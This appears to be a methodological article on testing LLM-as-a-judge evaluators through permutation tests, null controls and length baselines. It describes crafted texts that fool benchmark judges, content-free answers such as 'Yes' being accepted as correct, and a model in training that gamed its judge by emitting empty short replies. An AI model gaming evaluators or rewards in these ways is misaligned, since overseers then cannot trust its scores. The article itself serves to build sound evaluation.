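Shuffling the ground-truth labels tests whether a judge's verdicts are related to the truth. Two other shuffles look similar but answer different questions.

A tester can shuffle the labels that show which model wrote which answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had two judges grade reports by AI research agents on 65 questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. Both judges scored Gemini's agent above OpenAI's, by .692 to .620 under Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by .810 to .771 under Gemini 3 Flash. Each shuffle in the test swaps the two agents' scores on a random subset of questions. The gap was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = .003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = .219).

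The test doesn't use ground truth, so a small p-value means only that the judge consistently scores one system higher, which could happen because that system writes longer reports. The two p-values also don't show that the judges disagree, since both gaps favour the same agent. To find out whether they disagree, the tester would have to test the difference between the gaps.

A permutation test can also compare two judges on one labelled set. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compares ways of classifying Reddit replies to misinformation, takes two classifiers' predictions on 900 items and swaps the two predictions for each item with 50% probability, keeping the ground-truth labels fixed. If one classifier's actual lead is larger than nearly all the leads produced by repeating these random swaps, the lead probably isn't due to chance.

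A third shuffle applies to judges trained on labeled data, such as a fine-tuned safety classifier or a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations). A flexible enough classifier can fit any labels, including random ones. To measure how well it performs when the labels carry no signal, the tester shuffles the training labels, retrains from scratch, and evaluates the result as usual. This tests whether the training procedure can learn anything from the data that beats chance. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes it from shuffling after training, which tests whether one finished classifier beats chance.

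The retraining has to include every step that used the labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trains a classifier on language models' internal states, refitted it for each of 1,000 shuffles. Where the original procedure had used the labels to choose a setting, it repeated that choice inside every shuffle. It also gave all the items from one scenario the same relabelling, so that the clusters stayed intact. (The same control for probes on a judge's activations helps to show whether length alone could explain a result.)

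Beating the retrained baseline shows that the labels matter to the result, but they may matter because of a confound. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, trained probes to tell which of two datasets a brain recording came from. Every probe reached an AUC of 1.000, and with shuffled labels the average AUCs fell to between .488 and .506. The probes clearly passed the permutation test, but they had learned to identify the source dataset, a signal that researchers studying disease would want to exclude.

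### Power and multiple comparisons

A nonsignificant result may only mean that there were too few independent units. With Helm and Priebe's method, five wordings allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps, and two of these are always at least as extreme as the real one. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32 = .0625, however many shoppers answer. Their claim that power approaches 100% as shoppers are added, for any fixed number of wordings, can't hold for five or fewer wordings at the 5% level. In their experiments, 20 wordings with 5 repeats each gave more power than 5 wordings with 20 repeats each for nearly every model. For a safety evaluation, this suggests adding more prompts before sampling more replies to each one.

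On a large test set, even a nearly useless judge can get a very small p-value. For example, a judge that is right 52% of the time on 10,000 balanced replies gets a p-value of about .00003. A tester should report the p-value together with a measure of effect size, such as kappa or the two error rates.

Anyone who tests several judges also needs to correct for the number of tests. Holm's method sorts the k p-values and compares the smallest with .05/k, the next with .05/(k − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%. With 20 judges, the smallest p-value has to be .0025 or less for any result to be significant, which takes at least 399 shuffles. A test with 99 shuffles can't give a p-value below .01.

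Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix a wrong choice of unit. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 models by the efficiency of their code, which it measured directly, without a judge. The models solved the same 99 problems in seven languages, and the paper compared them in pairs using a related resampling method and Holm's correction. Of the 78 pairs, 53 differed significantly in speed when each combination of problem and language was treated as independent, compared with 42 when the results for each problem were kept together across languages.

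### A grouped test in practice

*UtilityBench*, a benchmark that scores models by how much harm their errors could do, contains a careful permutation test of language model judges. To estimate how serious a wrong answer to each of 15,000 questions would be, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed judges from several model families four questions at a time, asked which error would have the greatest consequences and which the least, and combined the choices into one scale. Then 25 graduate students did the same for 1,500 of the questions. The two rankings had a Spearman rank correlation of .71.

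A good part of this agreement could be trivial, because the questions come from sources as different as medical exams and school arithmetic. A judge could agree with people fairly well just by recognising medical questions and rating them all as serious, without distinguishing the worse medical errors from the milder ones.

Lei and colleagues therefore divided the 1,500 questions into 38 groups, by source and by whether the question had a proper answer or called for a refusal. They shuffled the judges' scores only within each group, so every shuffle kept the differences between groups. None of 9,999 shuffles reached .71, which gives p = (1 + 0)/10,000 = .0001.

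An ungrouped shuffle would also have removed the differences between groups, so a judge that could only tell medicine from arithmetic would easily have beaten it. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares language models' ratings of concepts with human ratings, used an ungrouped shuffle, so its result doesn't rule out agreement on broad differences alone. The grouped result means that, in at least some groups, the judges and students tended to agree on which errors were worse.

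The test doesn't show how strong the agreement is. With 9,999 shuffles, the lowest p-value it can return is .0001, whether the real correlation is slightly or far above the highest shuffled one. Shuffling within each source also doesn't rule out cues that vary within a source. If longer medical questions tend to describe sicker patients, a judge that scored by question length could still pass.

### A judge that only measures length

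Suppose that 40 of 50 long replies are harmful, and 10 of 50 short ones. A judge flags every long reply and no short one. It correctly flags 40 harmful replies and correctly leaves 40 harmless ones unflagged, so its accuracy is 80%. In a plain shuffle, 25 of its 50 flags would land on harmful replies on average. The chance of 40 or more doing so is about one in a billion, so the judge easily passes the test.

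If we now shuffle the labels only within each length group, every shuffle still has 40 harmful long replies and 10 harmful short ones. The judge flags all the long replies and none of the short ones, so its accuracy is 80% in every shuffle. This is at least as high as its accuracy on the real labels, so p = 1.

Compare a judge that catches 80% of the harmful replies and flags 20% of the safe ones, whatever their length.

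| | Judge that flags long replies | Judge that ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| Long replies flagged: harmful, safe | 40 of 40, 10 of 10 | 32 of 40, 2 of 10 |
| Short replies flagged: harmful, safe | 0 of 10, 0 of 40 | 8 of 10, 8 of 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| p, plain shuffle | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| Average accuracy, shuffles within length groups | 80% | 60.8% |
| p, shuffles within length groups | 1 | about 1 in a million |

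The two judges have the same total hits, misses and false alarms, so no metric computed from those totals can tell them apart. A plain shuffle can't either, because it only tests whether the verdicts are independent of the labels, and both judges' verdicts clearly are not. Rejecting independence doesn't show that a judge measures harm. Even the judge that passes the grouped test might be following some other cue, such as the absence of an apology.

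The average of the grouped shuffles includes some genuine signal, so it doesn't measure how much of the score length explains. In the table, the second judge ignores length completely, but its average is 60.8% instead of 50% because most harmful replies are long, so its correct flags fall mostly on long replies. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) proves for covariances that some of the genuine signal survives a grouped shuffle, and that more survives the more closely the labels follow the grouping variable.

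The average score on shuffled labels is still a useful warning of confounding. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, trained classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of how people walked. The patients were mostly older than the healthy volunteers. The AUC was above .81, but retraining on labels shuffled within groups of similar age and the same gender still gave about .7, compared with .5 for a plain shuffle. The classifiers had evidently learned to recognise age and gender as well as disease. In a subset of people matched on age and gender, the AUC from the grouped shuffles fell to about .5.

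The groups have to be narrow enough. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues split age into only two bands, the grouped shuffles missed much of the age effect; four bands captured more, and a fifth added nothing. Length needs the same care, since a judge could pass the test by flagging the longest replies within a broad "long" group. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) avoids this in one of its tests by shuffling only among words with the same number of letters. But replies rarely have identical lengths, and very narrow groups leave little to shuffle, because shuffling changes nothing in a group whose replies all have the same label. If every long reply were harmful and every short one safe, no grouped shuffle could separate length from harm, and the tester would have to find or write some long safe replies and short harmful ones.

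## What does a judge report when there is nothing to find?

A permutation test reuses verdicts the judge has already given, so it can't show how the judge would behave on kinds of input missing from the test set. To find that out, the tester has to run the judge again on inputs whose right verdict is obvious in advance, such as two identical answers, an answer that ignores the question, or a flawless text that the judge is asked to check for flaws. These tests need few or no human labels.

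### Identical answers

Usami and colleagues define a judge's "dark current" as the probability that it names a winner when both answers are identical. They borrow the term from engineering, where it means the small current a light sensor produces even in complete darkness. They measure this probability separately for answers that contain text and for blank ones (an empty string or only spaces).

Separating blank answers from those with text changed one of the paper's own results. Llama-3.1-8B judged 120 identical pairs and named a winner in 80 of them, a pooled rate of .667. All 80 were pairs of blank answers, and it declared a tie on all 40 pairs with text. Its fault was in handling missing answers, not in inventing preferences between ordinary ones, as the pooled rate suggests. The evidence for this fault is also limited. For each kind of blank, the judge received the same prompt 40 times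 at a temperature of zero, so the 80 verdicts amount to little more than two observations.

Blank replies occur in real evaluations, for instance when the tested model runs out of tokens. If a program removes them before they reach the judge, the judge's behaviour on blanks doesn't matter.

### The same answers in a test of usefulness

A judge that always answers "tie" has no dark current but misses every real difference, so Usami and colleagues added a positive control on the same material. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of six categories, including safety and mathematics. Each question came with a better and a worse answer of similar length. The judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of itself, and then with the worse answer in both orders.

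Each judge worked under two rubrics. The neutral instruction was to pick the better answer, and the strict one was to pick a winner only if its advantage was material. The researchers fixed two conditions for a pass in advance: the 95% upper bound on a judge's dark current had to be at most .05, and the 95% lower bound on its success at picking the better answer had to be at least .75. Ties, wrong picks and unreadable verdicts all counted as misses.

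The first two judges below took part in the original test, and the other two later repeated it on the same questions.

| Judge and rubric | Winners named in 102 identical pairs | Better answer picked (lower bound) | Ties in 204 verdicts | Wrong picks in 204 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 | .824 (.779) | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 | .588 (.539) | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 | .873 (.833) | 3 | 23 |
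| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 | .794 (.745) | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8, neutral | 0 | .907 (.868) | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8, strict | 0 | .897 (.858) | 2 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 | .892 (.853) | 12 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 | .868 (.824) | 15 | 12 |

Both original judges passed the null test under the strict rubric but failed the usefulness test, though Qwen3.6-35B fell short by only .005.

The strict Qwen2.5-32B is not clearly a worse judge than the neutral one. When it did name a winner, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% under the neutral rubric. The strict rubric also required a tie when the difference was small, and the benchmark's labels don't record how large each difference is, so some of its 67 ties may have been correct under that rubric. If we count its one unreadable verdict as a wrong pick, the strict version is preferable only when a tie is less than about 27%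 as bad as a wrong pick.

The null test also did not reveal the effect of answer order. Under the strict rubric, Qwen2.5-32B declared a tie on every identical pair, yet it picked the better answer 46% of the time in one order and 72% in the other.

### What zero events can establish

No winners in 102 identical pairs doesn't mean that a judge's dark current is zero. If the judge names a winner on a share r of such pairs, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

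upper bound = 1 − .05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 102 pairs the bound is .029, so the result is compatible with a judge that names a winner once in every 35 identical pairs. The same formula applies to any count of zero, so a safety judge that misses none of 50 harmful replies could still have a miss rate of almost 6%.

To show that a rate is below 5%, a tester needs at least 59 pairs with no events, or at least 124 pairs with two events. gpt-oss-120b did not pass under the neutral rubric because it had 2 events in 102 pairs, which gives an observed rate of 2% but an upper bound of 6.0%. Usami and colleagues stress that this result leaves the question open and is not evidence of a rate above 5%. The judge chose the first answer both times, but two cases are too few to diagnose a position bias.

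The bound assumes that the pairs are independent and that the judge is equally likely to err on each. It also applies only to material like that used in the test. The same gpt-oss-120b named no winner in 96 identical pairs of computer programs under either rubric.

### A weak category behind an overall pass

In a larger test, Usami and colleagues ran another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, on 485 further questions from RewardBench 2. It did not name a winner in any of the 485 identical pairs under either rubric, which lowers the upper bound to .006. It also passed the usefulness test under both rubrics, matching the benchmark's label in 86% of verdicts with the neutral rubric and 80% with the strict one.

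On questions that require the answer to follow a precise instruction, the strict judge matched the label in only 58 of 154 verdicts (38%), compared with 88% in the other categories combined. These questions made up 77 of the 485, too few to pull the overall score below the threshold.

The 38% may not be worse than guessing, because ties count as misses. The neutral rubric reached 59% on the same questions. Many safety evaluations use a judge mainly to check rules, and an evaluator planning to do so would still learn more from this category than from the overall pass.

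### Answers that are equal but not identical

Identical answers make an easy test because a judge can pass by noticing that they match, without assessing either. A harder test uses answers of equal quality in different words. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 such pairs for their first study. Both answers in a pair met the same checklist items, and each judge saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same answer won twice | Same position won twice | Winner in one order, tie in the other | Tie twice | Share of verdicts naming a winner |
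|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | .992 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | .258 |

Llama-3.1-8B had declared a tie on all 40 identical pairs with text, but it never declared one here. Those ties are therefore very weak evidence of how it treats answers of equal merit.

The first two judges look equally bad in the last column, but they have different faults, which appear when the tester swaps the order of the answers. A judge that prefers a position then picks the other answer, while a judge that prefers an answer's content or wording picks the same one again. If a tester counts a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, Llama-3.1-8B's false preferences fall from 60 pairs to 2. Qwen2.5-14B still has 27, nearly half the pairs, because it chose the same wording both times. Swapping can't remove that preference, and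 the test doesn't identify what in the wording caused it.

It is hard to prove that the answers in such pairs are equal. Usami and colleagues excluded 51 natural-language pairs from their results because no person had confirmed the equivalence, and used computer programs instead. For each of 96 small tasks, they had two correct programs, written differently, and a faulty one. They confirmed which were correct by running all three on every permitted input. Three judges under two rubrics declared a tie on all 96 equivalent pairs in both orders, and they also passed the usefulness test. The tasks came from eight simple templates, so harder code might give a different result.

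A judge that passes a null test can fail it after a small change to the prompt. On 32 of the tasks, the researchers also showed the judge a third program that it could not choose. Under the neutral rubric, this lowered the rate at which Qwen3.8 called equivalent programs a tie from 100% to 86%, and raised the rate at which it spotted the faulty program from 92% to 98%. The null test therefore has to use the same prompt as the real evaluation, including any material the judge is supposed to ignore.

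Labels on the answers can also affect verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) paired answers from the same model and labelled them in the prompt, using labels that carried no information about quality. For four of five judges, the share of verdicts for the answer that the label favoured rose by .18 to .49. The fifth mainly declared more ties. A second prompt design increased the shift to .56 or more for the same four judges, and a third reduced it to .01 or less for all five. The labels were the same in all three designs, so much of this false signal evidently came from the prompt.

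Identical answers barely test a judge that scores answers one at a time, because it reads the same input twice and, unless its sampling is random, will almost always return the same score. Its ties on different answers are more informative. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave the same score to 67% of pairs of different replies to one prompt. When there were four replies to choose from, at least two tied for the top score 99% of the time. The judge recovered much of the lost resolution when it compared pairs directly, so the model could make distinctions that its scores did not show. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* treats ties between answers with the same content as showing that a judge has resisted a bias, and ties between answers of moderately different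 quality as showing a loss of resolution.

### Answers that ignore the question

A grader should reject an answer that doesn't address the question. Thakur and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having their trivia judges grade dummy models. One answered "Yes" to everything, another answered "Sure", and a third repeated the question. A fourth, the positive control, returned a reference answer word for word.

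The judges were good at rejecting the repeated question but worse at rejecting "Yes" and "Sure", and some occasionally marked the reference answer wrong. Llama-2 70B accepted many of the dummy answers although its agreement with humans was fairly high, with a Scott's pi of .69. The same study's mixture model helps explain this. It estimates that Llama-2 70B graded 66% of answers without guessing and called 99% of the rest correct, so it should accept about a third of all wrong answers. Leniency lowers a judge's agreement with humans only slightly when most of the answers are right, as they were here.

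Thakur and colleagues suspect that a judge given an irrelevant answer may grade the reference answer in its prompt instead, but they did not test this. A judge could also reject every dummy answer and still accept most answers that are too vague to count as correct. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 34% of these vague answers, compared with 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with newer judges. They tested ten content-free replies on five sets of questions. Each judge had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. The last column below gives the judges' accuracy on VerifyBench, a public set of ordinary answers.

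| Judge | Content-free answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one answer on one set | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

These judges are nearly equally accurate on ordinary answers, but the share of empty answers they accept ranges from almost none to four in five. Qwen2.5-72B also had a kappa of .88 with human graders. A test set of genuine attempts contains few or no empty answers, so agreement on it can't reveal whether a judge accepts them.

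The rates also varied widely between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank answer on a set of general questions but accepted 58% of blank answers on a set of harder mathematics problems. A null test on one kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to a judge's error rate on another. These judges are now well behind the best models, so current rates could be much lower, but only a test of the judge in use can establish that.

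The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had the lowest acceptance rate in its model family. It was also nearly useless, with 55% accuracy on ordinary answers and a kappa of .10 for agreement with humans.

Having a judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. The average acceptance rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training helped much more. Master-RM-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Zhao and colleagues trained on an additional 20,000 examples of empty openings labeled "wrong". These examples did not include the ten test answers.

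Leaving the question out of the prompt also helped. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 88% of content-free answers when it saw the question and none when it didn't. On broader reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. The question may prompt the judge to work out its own answer, which then influences the verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports the opposite error, which fits the same explanation. With no source to check against, the judge in that study wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not account for the whole difference.

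### Accidents and deliberate gaming

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when someone tries to fool the judge. They ran "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction, through three benchmarks that used a GPT-4 judge. On one of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each reply with a reference model's reply to the same instruction, for 805 instructions. A fixed text that answers none of the instructions should win almost none of these comparisons.

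Texts written only to persuade the judge of their quality won less than 1% of comparisons. A fixed text crafted to make the judge misread its template had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best verified model scored 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified score was 8.96. The researchers optimised the text on other instructions, so it did not depend on access to the benchmark's questions.

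The same judge thus passed a plain null test easily but failed completely against a deliberate attack. A plain null test estimates how often a judge errs on material that nobody has optimised against it. A deliberate attacker searches for the rare input that makes the judge err, and a low average error rate provides almost no evidence about whether such an input exists.

Training a model against a judge can exploit the judge's weaknesses even when nobody intends an attack. Zhao and colleagues discovered this by accident while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge that awarded its rewards. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and stopped containing any solution, but the judge kept rewarding them, so training reinforced them. A developer who trains a model against a judge should therefore test the judge against optimised inputs. An evaluator who only scores a finished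 model, with a judge that played no part in its training, has more reason to rely on plain null tests.

### Faults that are not there

Testing a judge that looks for violations requires some inputs that contain none. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a judge from OpenAI checked whether a reply used any word on a list of more than 20 banned words. The researchers reviewed 18 of its verdicts that a second judge had disagreed with and found 16 faulty. Because they reviewed only disagreements, 16 of 18 is not the judge's overall error rate. In some of the faulty verdicts, the judge reported a banned word that appeared nowhere in the reply. More often, it flagged a word that was in the reply but not on the list, apparently because the meaning was related. This is one of the easiest null tests to run, because a program can check exactly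 whether a literal word is present.

The most informative fault-free inputs resemble the faulty ones. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) pairs each of 48 faults in documents with a decoy, a similar passage that contains no fault. It scores a judge by its catch rate on the faults minus its false alarm rate on the decoys, and counts a catch only if the judge gives the right reason. A judge that flags everything, or every passage of a suspicious type, scores at or near zero.

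Sometimes the false result comes from the parser that reads the judge's verdicts. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a run in which a judge graded 200 answers by a very small model to trivia questions. The output showed 190 correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, which was impossible because the researchers had read wrong answers themselves. The parser had searched the judge's text for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT", and the second word contains the first, so it recorded every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". A few dummy answers known to be wrong would expose this kind of bug, because their verdicts pass through the same parser.

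### Mismatched pairs

Many judges decide whether two texts fit together, such as an answer and its source. To measure how often a judge reports a fit by coincidence, the tester can pair each answer with the source from another item chosen at random.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak used this control on a language model grader, which decided whether a judge's complaint about a text pointed to an error that human annotators had marked. The grader could have inflated the results by crediting any complaint of the right general kind. When they paired the complaints with marked errors from other items, the grader reported a match in 0 of 298 cases on one dataset and 3 of 300 on another.

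That rules out one kind of mistake but doesn't show how generous the grader is on real pairs. A second grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, regraded the same real pairs. On the dataset where the first grader credited none of the mismatched pairs, it credited 96% of the real pairs from a judge that worked without the source, while Claude Haiku 4.5 credited 75%. Pairs mismatched at random are mostly easy to reject, and the two graders must have differed on complaints that came close to the marked error.

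The rate on mismatched pairs also depends on the format of the answers. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tests a method that accepts a model's answer only if it matches answers recovered from separate evidence. The method accepted about 76% of answers when each problem kept its own evidence, and about 1% on average across 1,000 shuffles of the evidence between problems. On multiple-choice questions, shuffling only reduced acceptance from 41.4% to 23.4%, because answers often match by luck when there are few letters to choose from. The 41.4% would therefore be misleading without the shuffled rate.

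Mismatching requests and replies removes the signal only if the right verdict depends on which request a reply is paired with. Suppose the film website's assistant covers many films, and the judge must decide whether a reply reveals the ending of the film in the request. A reply that gives away a different film's ending should then count as "kept". If the judge must instead decide whether the reply reveals any film's ending, the right verdict is still "revealed" after the swap. Similarly, dangerous instructions that answer a different harmful request are a failed attack under one jailbreak rubric and a harmful reply under another. The tester therefore has to settle the expected verdict before shuffling.

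### Withheld and substituted inputs

A tester can also remove something the judge is supposed to rely on. If the score stays the same, the judge probably wasn't using it. Kumar and colleagues had three judges decide whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims. Balanced accuracy was between .565 and .587 without the document and between .775 and .795 with it, so the judges did use the document. The score without the document is a stricter baseline than .50 because it includes whatever a judge can infer from how plausible a claim sounds.

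Giving a judge the wrong document produces a different result from giving it no document. On a set of question-answering tasks, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge another item's source.

| What the judge saw | Share of marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | .607 | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | .761 | 20.9 |
| The right source | .923 | 7.5 |

A tester who looked only at the errors found would conclude that an irrelevant source is helpful. The judge had simply complained more, and some of the additional complaints landed on real errors. (The counts are high partly because the researchers pooled the complaints from three runs.)

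Some judges barely react to an input that ought to matter. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two judges were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. These differences were well within chance. Average confidence rose slightly with both kinds of explanation. With 240 verdicts for each kind, the study could have missed a small benefit, but it found no evidence that the judges used the content of the real explanations.

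*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) changed the rule that a judge applies and checked whether the verdicts changed with it. Llama-3.1-8B scored .865 accuracy on this test, and five of six configurations of three commercial models scored well below that. The task had a confound, so the study treats the size of the effect as dependent on the judge and calls for a cleaner test.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives a clearer example of an unused input. Its judges had to distinguish AI agents that had completed a task from agents that had only appeared to. Five judge models were tested under a range of prompts, and none exceeded an AUC of .65. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet the full task specification, which was more than the agents had seen, its AUC went from .640 to .632. Its score was clearly too close to chance for the lack of improvement to mean that it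 already had everything it needed.

The same judges did worse than chance at separating false successes from honest failures, with AUCs between .18 and .30. They tended to rate an agent that openly failed as a greater failure than one that falsely appeared to succeed. AUCs this far below .50 mean that the errors were systematic. The study attributes them to the judges taking long, complex sequences of actions as evidence that the agent had finished the task, whether or not those actions had changed anything.

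## Could length or formatting alone explain the agreement?

The hypothetical judge that flagged every long reply was right 80% of the time because length happened to predict harm in its test set. On real data, a tester can train a simple classifier on surface cues such as length and formatting alone. Its score, the surface-only baseline, measures how well those cues predict the ground truth.

### Building the baseline

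For each reply, a short program counts things that need no understanding, such as words, bullet points, headings, bold phrases and digits. It can also record whether the reply opens with an apology. For a pair of answers, the features are the differences between the two sets of counts. The tester then fits a logistic regression:

P(first answer is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in bullet points) + …

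The constant a captures any tendency for the better answer to come first. The other coefficients can be positive or negative, so the classifier can learn "longer is better" from one dataset and "shorter is better" from another.

A classifier with several features and little data can fit chance patterns, so the tester has to score it on items it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester splits the data into five parts, trains on four, predicts the fifth, and repeats this until every item has a prediction. All replies to one prompt should go into the same part, because otherwise the classifier can score higher by training on near-copies of the test items.

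The comparison with the judge should use the same items and the same metric. Suppose a length-only classifier labels 72 of the film assistant's 100 replies correctly and the judge labels 80 correctly. If exactly one of them is right on 24 replies, the judge must be right on 16 of those and the classifier on 8. If each were equally likely to be right on any of those 24 replies, the judge would get 16 or more of them 7.6% of the time, so its lead could be due to chance.

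A high baseline shows that a cue such as length could explain the agreement, but finding out whether the judge uses that cue takes further tests. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) identified ten surface cues in a dataset of sentence pairs, then edited them out of the text to see whether two older language models trained on that data depended on them. BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. One cue raised the odds of a particular label tenfold, yet neither model relied on it.

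### Length and human labels on eight benchmarks

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained length-only classifiers on eight public sets of answer pairs with human labels. They also had 50 open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) choose between the answers. The last column averages each judge's preferences over both orders of the answers, which cancels position bias.

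| Benchmark | Length only | Judges, one order | Judges, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | .96 | .620 | .684 |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | .80 | .483 | .456 |
| RewardBench, easy part | .77 | .690 | .815 |
| MT-Bench | .62 | .626 | .697 |
| Chatbot Arena | .59 | .566 | .616 |
| JudgeBench | .52 | .516 | .545 |
| PKU-Safe | .51 | .564 | .608 |
| HH-RLHF | .49 | .551 | .582 |

On the easy part of RewardBench, the judges scored .815, but a rule that uses only length scores .77. On MT-Bench, judges who saw each pair in only one order did no better than a word count.

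In contrast, length alone scores .51 on PKU-Safe, whose labels concern safety, so it can't account for the judges' average of .608. That average is still unimpressive, since a judge would score the same by getting 22% of the pairs right and flipping a coin on the rest. But it includes some very small models, one with only 360 million parameters. Mistral-Small-24B, a larger member of the panel, scored .716 on 225 of the PKU-Safe pairs. This baseline used only length, so part of the judges' score could still come from another cue, such as the wording of refusals.

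The .96 on RewardBench 2 partly reflects how Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark. Each question in its safety category has one reply that doesn't comply and three that do, and refusals tend to be short. In another category, Focus, the wrong answers come from slightly altered prompts, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that many of these could be identified by their length and formatting.

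Even so, .96 looks too high for the benchmark as a whole. Ravuru and Srivastava tried 95 candidate cues on the questions about following precise instructions, which make up 160 of the 1,865, and none passed their tests. If length doesn't help predict the answers to those 160, a length rule would have to get practically all the remaining questions right to reach .96. Either Ravuru and Srivastava missed a cue, or the pairs that Mukherjee and Sitaram used differ from the full benchmark.

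### Comparing answers at equal length

When the baseline is high, the most direct control is to keep only pairs of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this to check a result about reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, mostly for use in training. A judge preferred answers selected with a new reward model to those selected with a standard one, possibly only because the new model favoured longer answers. Keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens left 100 to 250 pairs in each of three settings, and the judge preferred the new model's selections in 58%, 57% and 52% of them. The 95% interval around 58% runs from about 52% to 64% with 250 pairs, but from 48% to 68% with 100 pairs, which includes an even split. Matching is easy to understand, but it can leave too few pairs to show whether the preference remains.

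A tester can instead keep every pair and split them into those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, and the reverse is true for a judge that always picks the shorter one. Both judges therefore score 50% when the two accuracies are averaged with equal weight, whichever kind of pair is more common in the dataset. A large gap between the groups suggests that the judge follows length.

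Regression uses all the pairs and the size of each difference in length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applies it to a ranking of trained models by a GPT-4.1 judge. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise wins into scores, gives each model a strength s. The length-controlled version adds a term for the relative difference in length, d:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + c·d))

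The coefficient c accounts for the general association between length and winning, so the strengths describe a contest between answers of equal length. On the harder prompts, this adjustment lowered the score of the paper's own training method from 20.40 to 17.30. The method still scored higher than three alternatives, but the closest scored 16.93. The formula assumes that the same difference in relative length always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, which may be wrong when answers are very short or very long.

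### Test sets where the better-looking answer is worse

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, used a harsher test that breaks the usual link between appearance and quality. Their dataset, LLMBar, has 419 answer pairs, of which 319 are adversarial. In each adversarial pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, but the wrong answer often has a more engaging tone or a better format. For the largest adversarial group, the right answer came from a weak model and the wrong one from a stronger source responding to a similar but different instruction. The researchers then threw out any candidate pair that most of eight ChatGPT verdicts got right, and checked the rest by hand.

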